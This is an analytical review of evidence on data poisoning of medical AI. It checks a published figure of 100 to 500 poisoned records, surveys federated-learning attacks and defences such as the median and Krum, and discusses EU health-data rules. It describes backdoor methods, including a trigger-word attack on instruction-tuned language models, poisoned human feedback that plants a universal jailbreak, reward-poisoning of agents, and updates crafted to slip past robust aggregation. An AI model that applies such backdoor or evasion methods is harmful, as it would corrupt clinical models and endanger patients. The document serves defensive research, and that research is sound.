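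### Does the count or the rate matter for images?

No published study of medical images appears to vary the number of poisoned images separately from the size of the dataset. The experiments above kept the dataset the same size and poisoned more of its images, so the count and the rate rose together. For example, when Tamang increased the number of poisoned X-rays from 47 to 235, the rate rose from 1% to 5%.

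Comparing different studies doesn't solve the problem. At a poisoning rate of 1%, the attack on X-rays succeeded 98.9% of the time with 47 poisoned images, while the attack on electrocardiograms never succeeded with up to 85 poisoned recordings. The rates are the same and the counts are similar, so something else must explain the difference, such as the trigger, the network or the task, all of which differed.

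The best evidence on images comes from outside medicine. *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021) tested attacks on models that learn to match pictures with their captions. With 300 poisoned examples, the attack worked about equally well whether the training set had 50,000 examples or 3 million, so a sixtyfold fall in the proportion poisoned made no clear difference. With 75 poisoned examples, the attack stayed highly successful in training sets of up to a million but weakened at 2 million and 3 million.

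Dataset size therefore had only a slight effect on the minimum number of poisoned examples. As the dataset grew, 75 poisoned examples could eventually become too diluted to work, while 300 were more than enough at every size tested. This fits the theory for a trigger that never appears in clean data and broadly supports the range of 200 to 400. The result is relevant to medicine because MedCLIP learns from chest X-rays and radiology reports in a similar way, but it may not apply to ordinary classifiers, such as a pneumonia detector trained on labels, because they learn differently.

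For a dataset of 10,000 medical images, it is reasonable to expect that 200 to 400 poisoned images with a clear trigger could be enough, and fewer might work. Claiming that the same number would be enough for a million images goes well beyond the medical evidence, because the poisoned share would be 0.02% to 0.04%, which is 25 to 50 times lower than the lowest rate in the imaging experiments described here.

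Researchers could investigate much of this gap with public data. The MIMIC-CXR-JPG collection has 368,960 training images. They could train the same network on 10,000 images, 100,000 images and the full set, with 50, 250 and 1,000 poisoned images at each size, and keep the number of epochs fixed. If an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned images rather than their share of the training data, each number should work about equally well at every dataset size.

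Such a test would also need an untriggered version, because the pneumonia attack that Abtahi and colleagues describe may not involve a trigger. There is little evidence on untriggered attacks, and most of it concerns general damage. When Chang and colleagues corrupted the organ outlines in 10% of a set of abdominal CT scans, a model that traces those organs became only slightly less accurate. Its score for overlap with the correct outlines, where 1 is perfect, fell by 0.03, to 0.88. The same effort aimed at one group of patients might harm that group more, but the experiment did not test this.

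### The results as counts and rates

Counts marked "est." assume the 14,068 training records in Lyu and colleagues' version of MIMIC-III. "Up to" means the figure is based on the whole collection, because the size of the training portion is not given. The last two rows are not medical but are included for comparison.

| Study and task | Trigger | Poisoning count | Poisoning rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
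| Joe and colleagues, death in hospital, linear model | Pattern of missing values | 56 (est.) | 0.4% | 98% success |
| Joe and colleagues, death in hospital, four models | Pattern of missing values | 281 (est.) | 2% | Precision-recall area falls by up to 0.45 |
| Earlier attack on the same task | Noise in measurements | 422 (est.) | 3% | 98% success |
| Lyu and colleagues, death in hospital, from notes | Short strings of letters | Not given | Not given | 88% to 91% success |
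| Chang and colleagues, death in hospital, logistic regression | Small changes to measurements | 141 (est.) | 1% | 94% success |
| Chang and colleagues, death in hospital, reversed labels | None | 1,407 (est.) | 10% | Accuracy falls by 8.9 points in a decision tree, under 3 in other models |
| Chang and colleagues, electrocardiograms | Added wave | Up to 85 | 1% | 0% success |
| Chang and colleagues, electrocardiograms | Added wave | Up to 426 | 5% | 97.67% success |
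| Chang and colleagues, CT scans | None | Not given | 10% | Overlap score falls by 0.03 |
| Nwadike and colleagues, chest X-rays | Patch of pixels | Up to 44,848 | 40% | Nearly 100% success at the 0.6 cut-off |
| Khan and colleagues, X-rays and tissue slides | Patch and faint noise | About 3 in a two-class task | 5% | 82% to 100% success across all tasks |
| Tamang, small chest X-rays | White patch | 47 | 1% | 98.9% success |
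| Tamang, small chest X-rays | White patch | 235 | 5% | 99.9% success |
| Tamang, small chest X-rays | White patch | 471 | 10% | 100% success |
| *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, 50,000 to 3 million examples | Patch | 300 | 0.6% to 0.01% | Similar success at every size |
| *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, 1 million to 3 million examples | Patch | 75 | 0.0075% to 0.0025% | High success at 1 million, weaker at 2 and 3 million |

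## Experiments in which one hospital attacks a shared model

In nearly all the attacks described so far, the attacker poisoned a single training set. Hospitals that can't pool their patient data sometimes use federated learning, in which each hospital trains a copy of a shared model on its own records and passes on only the changes to the model. An attacker who controls one hospital's training system can alter those changes directly, without planting any records.

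### One round of federated learning

A typical round works like this.

1. A central server sends the current model to every hospital.
2. Each hospital trains the model on its own patients, often for a single pass through the data.
3. Each hospital sends back an update, a list of how much each of the model's parameters changed. The patient records stay where they are.
4. The server combines the updates, usually by averaging them, applies the result to the model and starts the next round. Many systems give hospitals with more records a larger weight in the average.

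An attacker who can only add or edit records at one hospital can influence step 2, but has to accept whatever update the training produces. If the attacker controls the hospital's training system, they can send any update they like in step 3. The success of that attack depends on how many institutions the attacker controls and how unusual an update the server will accept, not on the number of poisoned records.

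### Why one update can dominate an average

Suppose a shared model averages updates from 20 hospitals, weighted equally, and 19 of them send updates that raise a certain parameter by 1. If the twentieth sends −39, the average is (19 − 39)/20 = −1, so the parameter falls instead of rising. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proves that a single malicious member who knows the other updates can set any weighted average to any value. Adding honest hospitals doesn't help, because the attacker can send a larger number.

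Averaging, however, weakens an attack by someone who can only plant records. Abtahi and colleagues give the example of 50 institutions that contribute 20,000 records each, where one institution has 250 poisoned records. In the earlier simple model of a rare trigger, 250 records raised the trigger's weight by about 1.6 over four epochs of ordinary training. In a federation, the other 49 institutions do not change that weight, so four rounds of one epoch each would raise it by only 1.6/50, or about 0.03. That multiplies the odds of the attacker's label by 1.03 instead of nearly five. More rounds would increase the effect, but an institution that controls its own update could cancel the dilution immediately by multiplying the update by 50.

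Abtahi and colleagues also list a simulated federation in which 250 poisoned records at one member, among 10,000, gave a success rate of at least 60%. Their table doesn't give the number of members, a figure that seems crucial given this calculation.

### The median and Krum

Robust aggregation replaces the average with a rule that limits the influence of extreme updates. The simplest such rule takes the median of each parameter separately. In the example with 20 hospitals, the median is still 1 whatever the twentieth hospital sends. As long as most hospitals are honest, the median of each parameter can't fall outside the range of the honest values.

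That range can still include harmful values. *Fall of Empires* (2019) gives an example with five members. Three honest members send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, which average 0.1, and two malicious members send −4 and −2. The median of all five is −0.1. An honest member sent that value, but it moves the parameter in the opposite direction from the honest average.

Blanchard and colleagues designed a rule called Krum, which compares whole updates. The server assumes that at most f of the n members are malicious. It scores each update by adding up its squared distances to the n − f − 2 updates closest to it, and applies only the update with the lowest score. The server ignores the more distant updates because, if it compared each update with all the others, some attackers could send extreme updates to shift the overall average while another sent an update at that shifted average to get the lowest score.

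Krum's guarantee requires n to be greater than 2f + 2, so with 20 hospitals f can be at most 8. With f = 8, the server compares each update with its 10 closest neighbours. At most seven of a malicious update's neighbours can also be malicious, so it has to be close to at least three honest updates to get a low score.

| Members | Most malicious members the median can tolerate | Most Krum can tolerate |
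|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 |
| 20 | 9 | 8 |
| 27 | 13 | 12 |

To prove their guarantee, Blanchard and colleagues also assume that honest updates vary randomly, and only slightly, around the same correct update. For 20 hospitals and f = 8, their formula requires the typical distance between an honest update and the correct one to be less than about 3.5% of the correct update's length. For f = 1, the limit is about 15%. Hospitals with different scanners and patients may well differ by more than that, in which case Krum might still work but the proof would not apply.

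Even the best possible rule lets an attacker shift the model somewhat. In *Byzantine Machine Learning*, Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) define a rule's error as the distance between its result and the average of the honest updates. They prove that when f of n hospitals are malicious, the worst-case error of any rule is at least √(f/(n − 2f)) times the typical distance of the honest updates from their own average. An attacker can therefore push the model further when the honest hospitals differ more. With 20 hospitals, the multiplier is 0.24 for one malicious member and 1.4 for eight.

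### Attacks that stay close to honest updates

Early attacks on federated learning were often crude. *GuardFed* (2025) describes some that reversed an update or replaced part of it with zeros or random numbers, which made the altered update easy to detect. Later attackers kept their updates close to those from honest participants.

In 2019, Bhagoji and colleagues showed that a single malicious participant could make a shared model misread chosen inputs while it otherwise worked normally. The attack on Krum in *Fall of Empires* uses several malicious members, who all send the same small update pointing away from the honest average. The distances between these updates are zero, which lowers their scores. The proof covers a case in which nearly half the members are malicious and know every honest update. In 2020, Fang and colleagues designed attacks specifically for Krum, the median and similar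 rules that substantially increased the resulting models' error.

Some newer defences test each update's performance on data that the server holds. *GuardFed* describes these as more resilient than rules based on statistics alone. But such a test, like routine validation, could easily miss a backdoor.

### Experiments on medical data

Raggio, Bucher and colleagues (2026), in *Security Analysis of a Federated Learning Framework for Medical Image-to-Image Translation*, tested an attack that changes a centre's training records but not its training software. Their model turns a brain MRI into a synthetic CT scan, which doctors can use to plan radiotherapy. Four centres, with 14 to 29 patients each, trained it over 20 rounds. The researchers poisoned one centre at a time by blending random noise into all of its training images.

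The table shows the average error on patients from a fifth centre, which took no part in the training. Errors are in Hounsfield units (HU), the brightness scale of CT scans, on which air is about −1,000 and water is 0. At 100% noise, nothing of the original images remained.

| Poisoned centre | 10% noise: average | 10% noise: median | 50% noise: average | 50% noise: median | 100% noise: average | 100% noise: median |
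|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 107 | 109 | 107 | 109 | 107 | 109 |
| A, 15 patients | 111 | 111 | 122 | 116 | 192 | 115 |
| B, 14 patients | 104 | 108 | 117 | 115 | 223 | 111 |
| C, 21 patients | 119 | 109 | 180 | 119 | 624 | 124 |
| D, 29 patients | 121 | 109 | 207 | 114 | 787 | 131 |

With plain averaging, training one centre on pure noise made the synthetic scans useless. The damage was worst when the poisoned centre was one of the two largest, which Raggio and colleagues attribute to the amount of data those centres contributed. Using the median instead prevented most of the damage, but when centre D trained on pure noise, the error at centre C was still about 30 HU above normal.

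At 10% noise, the median's advantage was less consistent. Raggio and colleagues suggest that so little noise may look like ordinary differences between scanners. An attacker could exploit this, although the attack also did much less harm at this level. Errors varied by about 10 HU between patients, so a gap of a few units in the table means little.

The poisoned centre was one of four and held between 18% and 37% of the patients. To do the same, an insider would have to alter every training image at a centre, which is much harder than slipping in a few hundred. The attack used no trigger and was meant to damage the model for everyone, so the results don't show how many records a backdoor would need. The federation was too small for the researchers to use Krum.

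Backdoor attacks have higher success rates. In *Secure yet fragile*, compromised members planted backdoors in shared models that classify medical images. With plain averaging, the attack succeeded up to 99.93% of the time on slides of bowel tissue and up to 100% on images of kidney cells. FedPer, a method in which each member keeps part of the model to itself, reduced success to zero on CT images of organs but remained highly vulnerable on the kidney cells. Neither method was designed to resist attackers, so these results don't show how well the median or Krum would have worked.

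Researchers often test robust aggregation against a larger share of attackers than a hospital network is likely to face. *Byzantine robust federated learning for heterogeneous brain MRI using multisignal gradient fingerprinting* uses federations in which 30% or 40% of the members are malicious. Some of its attackers multiply their updates by 10 or 30, which requires control of the training system. Others change labels with a probability of 50% or 90%, which requires only access to the records if the attacker can reach enough of them.

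### Who can alter an update

Chang and colleagues class malicious federated updates as control of the model, which they treat separately from control of the training data. They think cybercriminals generally can't get this control, though a company that provides a hospital's machine-learning service might have it. A radiology technician who can add scans to an archive would not have it. The proof that one member can dominate an average therefore doesn't apply to a routine insider, and neither do experiments in which attackers multiply their updates. Under this classification, the attacker in the hypothetical pathology network that Abtahi and colleagues describe also needs control of the model, because that attacker sends poisoned updates.

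Privacy protection can make altered updates harder to stop. Raggio and colleagues found that a server could often tell whether a particular patient's scans were in a centre's training data, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.92 to 0.99 (0.5 is guessing). Secure aggregation, which uses cryptography to reveal only the sum of the updates, reduced this to between 0.23 and 0.56. But a server that receives only the sum can't calculate a median or run Krum in its usual form. The study tested secure aggregation and the median separately, so its results don't show that a federation can use both protections at once.

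### The European Health Data Space

The European Health Data Space is an EU system for using health data from different countries in research, policymaking and other work beyond patient care. Abtahi and colleagues warn that 3 to 5 compromised member states, or 11% to 19% of the 27, could poison models trained through it if robust aggregation is not mandatory. They don't explain how they arrived at this range.

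With plain averaging, their range is too high, because one member state (3.7%) would be enough if the attacker could alter its updates. With robust aggregation, five malicious states is well below the theoretical limits of 12 for Krum and 13 for the median. Attackers could still do some harm below those limits. By Bareilles and colleagues' formula, the worst-case error of any aggregation rule is at least 0.38 times the spread of the honest updates with three malicious states, and at least 0.54 times with five. For MultiKrum, a version of Krum that averages several of the best-scoring updates, the worst case with five malicious states is between about 1.1 and 2.0 times that spread by their bounds.

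Whether an error of that size would harm patients depends partly on how much the member states differ. Abtahi and colleagues see this variety as a defence, because unusual disagreement between national models could reveal an attack. But variety also makes unpoisoned models disagree more, so an attack is harder to detect. The medical experiments described here don't settle the question, because the malicious share was 25% in Raggio and colleagues' tests and 30% to 40% in the brain MRI study.

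The figure of 27 also assumes that every member state takes part in the same model. If a project used data from only five countries, three compromised countries would be a majority, and neither the median nor Krum could guarantee protection.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2025/327* (2025) doesn't require federated learning, although Abtahi and colleagues describe the system as connecting the member states "through federated learning". The law requires national health data access bodies to provide access only through secure processing environments, where approved users can work on the data under supervision. A recital, which explains the law's aims, says that questions should go to the data "whenever possible" instead of the data moving. However, Article 75 allows the European Commission to host data from several countries in a single environment.

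Guidance on the law draws the same distinction. *D7.4 Technical specification for Health Data Access Bodies* (Lehväslaiho, Lodenius and colleagues, 2026) says that its requirements for linking secure environments go beyond what the law requires, and calls federated computing an active area of research. TEHDAS2, the EU-funded project that published it, separates the stand-alone environments the law requires from the broader system needed for federated computing. The Dutch organisation Health-RI reads the recital as preferring federated analysis, but lists pooling the data as another option.

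If a project pools its data, a member state has no updates to alter, so an attacker would have to plant records instead. Records planted in five countries would all enter the same training set. Developers could then use detection methods that need the whole training set, such as those Tamang tested on X-rays. The law also limits who can change data inside a secure environment and requires access logs, but neither measure would reveal a false record that a hospital had uploaded as genuine.

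The Commission has until 26 March 2027 to adopt the detailed technical rules. It published a draft on the cross-border network for comment in September 2026, according to Europalov (2026), a Norwegian site that follows EU legislation. Abtahi and colleagues want the Commission to use these rules to set security requirements.

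## The review behind the figure of 100 to 500 records

The estimate that 100 to 500 poisoned records are enough for an attack comes from a table in which Abtahi and colleagues summarise earlier research. Each row of the table cites one main paper. Those papers report real attacks, but most of the counts, success rates and dataset sizes in the table don't match those in the papers.

### How the authors built the table

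The review appeared in the Journal of Medical Internet Research in January 2026. Farhad Abtahi and Fernando Seoane of the Karolinska Institute in Stockholm wrote it with Iván Pau and Mario Vega-Barbas of the Technical University of Madrid. They searched security and medical AI research from 2019 to 2025 and chose 41 studies for their rigour and relevance to health care. They gave priority to studies that reported reproducible attacks with numerical results, assumed a realistic attacker such as an insider, and targeted types of model that hospitals use.

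The range of 100 to 500 records matches the lowest and highest counts in the review's table. The review includes no new attack experiments, and it does not pool the results it covers as a meta-analysis would, by putting them on a common scale and weighting them.

| Type of model | Suggested medical use | Poisoned records | Success rate | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, 0.6 to 13 billion parameters | Documentation and diagnosis | 250–500 | 60%–80% | 1 million to 100 million tokens |
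| Language model trained on human feedback, 7 to 13 billion parameters | Decision support | 100–250 | 60%–75% | 1,000 to 100,000 records |
| Convolutional network, the standard older design for images | Radiology and pathology | 100–500 | 70%–95% | 10,000 to 1 million images |
| Vision transformer, a newer design borrowed from language models | Medical imaging | 200–400 | 65%–85% | 100,000 to 1 million images |
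| Language model fine-tuned by federated learning | AI shared between institutions | 250 | At least 60% | 10,000 records per member |
| Reinforcement-learning agent, which learns from rewards | Scheduling | 150–300 | 65%–80% | 10,000 to 50,000 episodes |

The second column lists places where a hospital might use such a model. The six rows cite five papers, none of which tested a clinical system.

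The review's preprint, *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Healthcare AI Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2025), describes a particular focus on studies that demonstrated successful attacks. Because of that focus, the review's table can show that attacks with a few hundred records sometimes work, but not how often they fail.

### Language models and James Bond

For the first row, the review cites an experiment in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (Wan, Wallace and colleagues, 2023). Instruction tuning is fine-tuning that teaches a language model to follow written requests. The experiment used models with 770 million to 11 billion parameters, and the training data came from ten collections of about 500 examples each. Half concerned whether a text was favourable, and half whether a comment was toxic.

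The researchers used the name James Bond as the trigger, aiming to make the models judge any text containing it as positive. They took negative texts that mentioned Bond, labelled them positive and spread them over five of the ten collections. With 100 of these, a 3-billion-parameter model misjudged an average of 92.8% of negative texts that mentioned him, across 13 tasks it had not trained on. A clean-label version, which used only texts that really were positive, succeeded 55.6% of the time with 100 examples, 71.6% with 200 and 77.6% with 400.

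The first row's success rate of 60% to 80% is close to these clean-label results and below the 92.8%. It is a reasonable summary of this one fine-tuning attack on ordinary English text. But 100 examples made up about 2% of the training data, and Wan and colleagues did not test whether 100 would still be enough in a much larger dataset.

They also got very different success rates from the same number of poisoned examples. When they stopped training after two epochs instead of ten, the success rate with 100 mislabelled examples fell from 92.8% to 21.4%. When they cut the step size to a tenth, it fell to 29.9%. Both results fit the earlier calculation of a trigger's weight, which depends on repetition and step size as well as the number of examples.

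In a second attack, the researchers tried to make a model fail at any task when the trigger phrase appeared. They kept the number of poisoned examples at 756 and varied how many of the training tasks contained them. With all 756 in two tasks, adding the trigger lowered the model's scores on new tasks by 10.6 points, compared with 8.1 for an unpoisoned model. With the same number spread over 36 tasks, the scores fell by 42.9 to 46.0 points. If hospital models behave similarly, someone who can add records in only one department might achieve much less than the number of records suggests.

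The row on federated learning cites the same paper, but Wan and colleagues trained every model in one place and mention federated learning only as other people's work. Abtahi and colleagues describe a simulated federation with one malicious member, but the instruction-tuning experiment included no such federation. Its results cannot be applied to one either, because averaging would dilute the effect of one member's poisoned records.

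### Poisoned human feedback

Developers often finish training a language model with human feedback. People compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices, and then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) considered an attacker who is one of the people comparing answers. The attacker writes harmful requests that end in a secret word, then marks the more harmful answer as better. The researchers simulated this on a public dataset of about 42,500 comparisons, using models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters.

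After training with 212 poisoned comparisons, or 0.5% of the total, the smaller reward model preferred the wrong answer 57.5% of the time when the secret word was present, compared with 26.7% without poisoning. That number of poisoned comparisons falls within the review's range of 100 to 250 for this type of model.

But users talk to the language model, not the reward model. A backdoor that worked for harmful requests in general appeared in the language model only when about 5% of the comparisons (roughly 2,100) were poisoned. About 3% (1,300) were enough if the attacker targeted a single topic, such as murder, or if the final stage of training ran twice. In this experiment, poisoning less than 1% of the data worked only on the reward model, although Abtahi and colleagues write that attacks on human feedback succeed at that level.

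Rando and Tramèr also conclude that the poisoning rate matters more than the absolute number of poisoned requests seen in training, which is the opposite of the review's main claim. They base this on a comparison in which 3% poison over two epochs worked less well than 5% over one. The model saw poisoned requests about 2,550 times in the two-epoch run and about 2,100 times in the one-epoch run, so repeating records worked less well than adding new ones. This weakens the argument that 250 records are enough because the model sees each of them three to five times. But it doesn't show that the rate matters more than the count, because the dataset stayed the same size and 5% also meant more poisoned records than 3%.

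The review's count may still be about right for a small dataset. If a hospital has 5,000 comparisons, an attacker would need to poison 250 of them to reach 5%. With 100,000 comparisons, the top of the range in the table, the attacker would need to poison 5,000.

### Image models

Abtahi and colleagues cite a 2019 journal version of *BadNets* for their row on convolutional networks. In the original 2017 version, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg planted backdoors in two kinds of image model. The first classified handwritten digits, and its trigger was a bright pixel or a small pattern in the corner of the image. When the single-pixel trigger was meant to make the model label one chosen digit as another, it failed on at most 0.09% of the images containing it.

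The researchers report that the attack still worked when only 10% of the training images were poisoned. The standard training set has 60,000 images of digits, so 10% is about 6,000 images, or 12 times the review's upper figure of 500.

The second model detected traffic signs in photographs and was trained on a collection of 8,612 images. When a yellow square or a picture of a bomb or flower was added to a stop sign, the model classified it as a speed-limit sign 90% to 94% of the time. Gu and colleagues do not give the number of poisoned images in this experiment. They also retrained a poisoned model on clean Swedish signs, as a hospital might adapt a model it had bought. The backdoor survived in a weaker form. The retrained model's accuracy was 74.9% without the trigger and 61.6% with it, a difference of 13.3 points, compared with 2.5 points in an unpoisoned model.

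Neither experiment varied the size of the dataset, yet Abtahi and colleagues cite *BadNets* for their claim that dataset size does not affect the number of poisoned images needed. Their table also describes tests on the CIFAR and ImageNet photograph collections and on some medical images, none of which Gu and colleagues used in 2017.

*Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, which is already in the review's reference list, did test different dataset sizes and would have been a better source for this claim. Abtahi and colleagues cite it instead to show that backdoors can survive later training. It would have supported a constant count for one type of image model, though not for the ResNet and DenseNet classifiers in their table.

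The row on vision transformers has a more basic problem. It cites a 2018 paper, which predates both the review's search period and vision transformers, which first appeared in 2020. *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks*, by Liu, Ma and colleagues, assumes that the attacker has a finished model but none of its training data. The attack has three steps.

1. The attacker searches for a trigger that strongly activates a few chosen neurons inside the model.
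2. They work backwards from the model to generate artificial inputs that it recognises with high confidence. These stand in for the missing training data.
3. They retrain part of the model on these inputs, with and without the trigger, so that the trigger produces the output they want.

Liu and colleagues attacked models for recognising faces, speech and age, judging the attitude of sentences, and driving. When the trigger was added to inputs from the original data, the poisoned models gave the attacker's chosen answer 96.58% of the time on average. Their error on ordinary inputs rose by an average of 2.35%.

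This attack involves no poisoned records to count, because the attacker changes the finished model instead of adding records to the developer's training data. Fendley and colleagues would call this model poisoning. The row's figures of 200 to 400 images and 65% to 85% success therefore don't follow from this attack.

### Agents that learn from rewards

The last row covers reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions, receives a reward for each and learns to choose those that earn the most over time. Abtahi and colleagues added this row after the preprint. Its source is *SleeperNets* (Rathbun, Amato and Oprea, 2024), which tested agents in six simulations: two video games, two driving tasks, robot navigation and Bitcoin trading.

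The attacker in this study has broken into the computer that trains the agent. They let the agent finish a full run of the task, called an episode, then choose a small share of its time steps to poison. At each of these, they add the trigger to what the agent observed and replace the reward. In the idealised version of the attack, the new reward is

1[target action] − γV.

The first term is 1 if the agent took the target action, the one the attacker wants, and 0 otherwise. V is the total reward the agent can expect from the next step onwards, and γ is the weight it gives to future reward. The agent judges an action by adding γV to the immediate reward, so the two γV terms cancel, leaving 1 for the target action and 0 for every other action. The attacker also adjusts the reward for the previous step so that the agent's ordinary behaviour stays the same.

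The attacker can only estimate V, but the attack still succeeded 100% of the time in all six simulations, whereas the review gives a success rate of 65% to 80%. The counts don't match either, because Rathbun and colleagues set the amount of poison as a share of time steps, while the review lists 150 to 300 poisoned records in 10,000 to 50,000 episodes. In a simulated motorway merge, the attack succeeded more than 95% of the time with 0.25% of the steps poisoned. In one of the video games, the researchers reduced the share to 0.001% by adding poison only when the attack was working less than perfectly. If training consisted of 10,000 episodes of 100 steps each, those shares would be 2,500 steps and 10 steps.

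A fake entry in a hospital's scheduling feedback is also much weaker than this attack. It might change a reward, but it would not let the attacker watch the agent's training and calculate each false reward based on what they see.

### Other possible sources for the numbers

Ten supplementary references also support the table, so some of its figures may come from them. The published version lists these references together in a footnote, without matching them to rows. The preprint's table matches them to rows but has only five rows. It gives three supplementary sources for federated learning and one for vision transformers, and the vision transformer source is also listed in the row on convolutional networks.

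Some entries also resemble Souly and colleagues' study. Their models had 600 million to 13 billion parameters, exactly the range in the first row, whereas those in the instruction-tuning paper had 770 million to 11 billion. Souly and colleagues also tested 250 and 500 poisoned documents, and their fine-tuning datasets had 1,000 to 100,000 clean records, the range in the second row.

If the first row draws on that study, it still has two errors. Souly and colleagues pretrained their models on billions of tokens, while the table gives 1 million to 100 million. They also measured the pretraining attack by perplexity, so the success rate of 60% to 80% does not come from that experiment.

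### What a single range leaves out

None of the studies found that 100 poisoned records give a success rate of about 60% and 500 give about 95%, though the table could easily be read that way. In the James Bond experiment, 100 examples succeeded 92.8% of the time with false labels in the 3-billion-parameter model, but only 24.8% of the time with correct labels in the smallest model. Both results fit a count of 100, so a hospital can't work out from the range which success rate to expect.

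The design of the attack can matter even more. Rathbun and colleagues compared their attack with two older ones, using the same poisoning budget, kind of agent and task for all three. In the motorway simulation, theirs succeeded 100% of the time and the others 57.2% and 0.2%.

The records are not comparable either. A poisoned record may be a labelled sentence, a comparison of two answers or an image, and poisoning in a simulation is measured as a share of time steps. A success may mean a wrong label, a harmful answer or a single wrong action. The counts also differ too much to justify combining them. For human feedback alone, the count ranges from 212 to about 2,100, depending on whether success means corrupting the reward model or the finished model.

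The success rates also apply only to inputs that contain the trigger, as Abtahi and colleagues state in a note to the table. If a trigger appeared in one scan in a thousand and worked 60% of the time, the backdoor would affect 0.06% of scans. An untriggered attack on a whole demographic group could affect far more patients.

### The authors' own caveats

Abtahi and colleagues state that the table's figures come from controlled laboratory experiments, and that attack success varies with the benchmark, trigger and task. They do not present the table as a test of working hospital systems. They describe their attack scenarios as hypothetical, and add that real feasibility may depend on a hospital's security and how it uses its models.

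The review also acknowledges that the studies it covered tested models of up to 13 billion parameters, while health care increasingly uses models with 100 billion to more than 340 billion. It describes the evidence that the number of poisoned records needed stays nearly constant as suggestive, but calls for tests on larger models before anyone relies on that finding for them. It also warns that limiting the search to English-language studies may have biased the results.

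Some of these caveats are clearer in the published review than in the preprint. The published table has a column on study conditions, which lists the human feedback as synthetic and the federation as simulated, so readers can tell that the figures are not measurements from hospitals.

However, the caveats don't cover the mismatches with the cited papers. They are also in tension with the review's claim that 100 to 500 records are enough regardless of dataset size. The authors ask for more testing on larger models but treat the effect of larger datasets as settled, even though none of the five papers cited in the table's rows tested it.

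### Using the figure for planning

A hospital can sensibly plan its defences around an attack that uses a few hundred poisoned records. The evidence for this figure is strongest for language models that the hospital fine-tunes itself. To test its screening, the hospital's security team could, for example, add 100 harmless marked records to a copy of the training data and count how many the screening finds.

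The attacks by Tamang and by Khan and colleagues worked with fewer than 100 records, so 100 is not a safe lower limit. An alarm that went off only at 100 suspicious records would miss both.

The figure has much weaker support as a measured minimum. Only two of the five papers report a minimum that can be converted into a number of records. Wan and colleagues put the minimum for their clean-label attack at 100 examples, the bottom of the review's range. Rando and Tramèr needed about 2,100 for a general backdoor in the finished language model, roughly four times the top of the range. Neither number comes from clinical data, and neither paper reports how its number would change with a larger dataset.

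## What access the attacker is assumed to have

A few hundred poisoned records are a threat only if someone can get them into the training data. Abtahi and colleagues assume that ordinary hospital staff can do this, and their conclusion depends on that assumption as much as on the number of records.

### The routine insider

In the main threat model, the attacker is an employee who adds data to hospital systems as part of normal work. This person knows roughly what kind of model the hospital uses, but can't touch the model's code, the system that trains it or the software that runs it. They can change only the data their job lets them change.

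Abtahi and colleagues name five groups of staff who fit this description. In their preprint, Abtahi and colleagues match four of them to the access they have:

- radiology technicians can use the PACS;
- pathology laboratory staff take images of specimens;
- clinical data analysts extract data from the EHR;
- research coordinators combine data from several institutions.

The fifth group, staff who write records in the EHR, appears only in the published version.

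When a technician adds an image, someone else's report usually determines its label. An analyst or coordinator may handle images and labels together after export, and could change both without altering the patient's medical record. But a hospital presumably has far fewer analysts and coordinators than staff who can add a scan or a note. The model therefore combines the large number of people who have weak access with the strong access that only a few have.

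Abtahi and colleagues also say that such attacks need minimal technical skill, yet their PACS scenario involves "carefully crafted" images. Giving an X-ray a false label takes no special skill, but designing a correctly labelled image that misleads a network usually takes software and some knowledge of the network.

### Eight scenarios

The review applies its threat models to eight hypothetical attacks.

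| Target system | Attacker | Access needed | Assumed poisoning count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia detector | Hospital insider | PACS | 250–300 in 1 million images |
| Language model for clinical decisions | Hospital insider | Feedback used for fine-tuning | 100–200 in 1,000–5,000 examples |
| Operating-room scheduling agent | Hospital insider | Feedback on schedules | Not given |
| Pathology classifier trained by 20–50 institutions | One compromised institution | Its own training and updates | Not given |
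| AI scribe, and models trained on its notes | 200–500 recruited patients | Medical appointments | Not given, but under 0.1% of the data |
| Organ allocation model | Insider at the allocation network or a transplant centre | Past allocation records | 500–1,000 in over 100,000 records |
| Model that allocates intensive-care beds and ventilators in a crisis | Insider | Records of past crises | 300–500 |
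| Foundation model sold to hospitals | Foreign state, vendor's employee or competitor | The vendor's training process | 1,000–2,000 |

Only the first three scenarios clearly involve a routine insider. The organ and crisis scenarios require someone to alter records of past decisions, which few people do as part of their normal work. The pathology scenario requires control of an institution's training system.

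An institution that could only poison its own records would probably achieve less. Chang and colleagues simulated this with electrocardiograms divided among 100 participants. When 20 participants each poisoned 10% of their recordings, at most about 170 recordings in total, the backdoor worked 22.8% of the time. When 20 each poisoned 40%, it worked 60.3% of the time. The pathology scenario has only one compromised institution.

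Two of the assumed counts are above the review's range of 100 to 500. Abtahi and colleagues describe the organ scenario as extrapolated and the context of the crisis scenario as speculative, so neither count was measured.

### Can the PACS insider change the label?

In the pneumonia scenario, the insider wants the retrained detector to miss the disease in certain demographic groups. The most direct way is to add X-rays from patients in those groups that show pneumonia but are labelled "normal". But if the label comes from the radiologist's report, as in the system that Johnson and colleagues documented, an X-ray that shows pneumonia will usually get the correct label. The insider would also need access to the report, the label or the link between image and report, and Abtahi and colleagues don't say that the insider has it.

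In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kulkarni, Chan and colleagues (2024) tested a similar scenario in which the attacker could change only the labels. They trained pneumonia detectors on about 18,500 chest X-rays. Each time, they chose a group of patients by age, sex or both, and changed between 5% and 100% of that group's pneumonia labels to "no finding". The detectors missed more pneumonia in the targeted group, while their overall performance held up.

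To measure how concentrated the harm was, the researchers compared the targeted group's miss rate with the whole model's as they changed more labels, and fitted a curve to the difference. A higher slope means the group's miss rate rose further above the whole model's. The slope was 3.91 for women and 3.59 for men. Among the age groups with enough patients to analyse, it ranged from 0.94 for people aged 40 to 60 to 3.85 for those under 20.

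Some of the harm spread to similar patients. When the attack targeted people aged 60 to 80, the slope was 2.54 for them and 1.74 for those aged 40 to 60. The bias against the older group was almost as strong on X-rays from two other collections, with slopes of 2.45 and 2.41.

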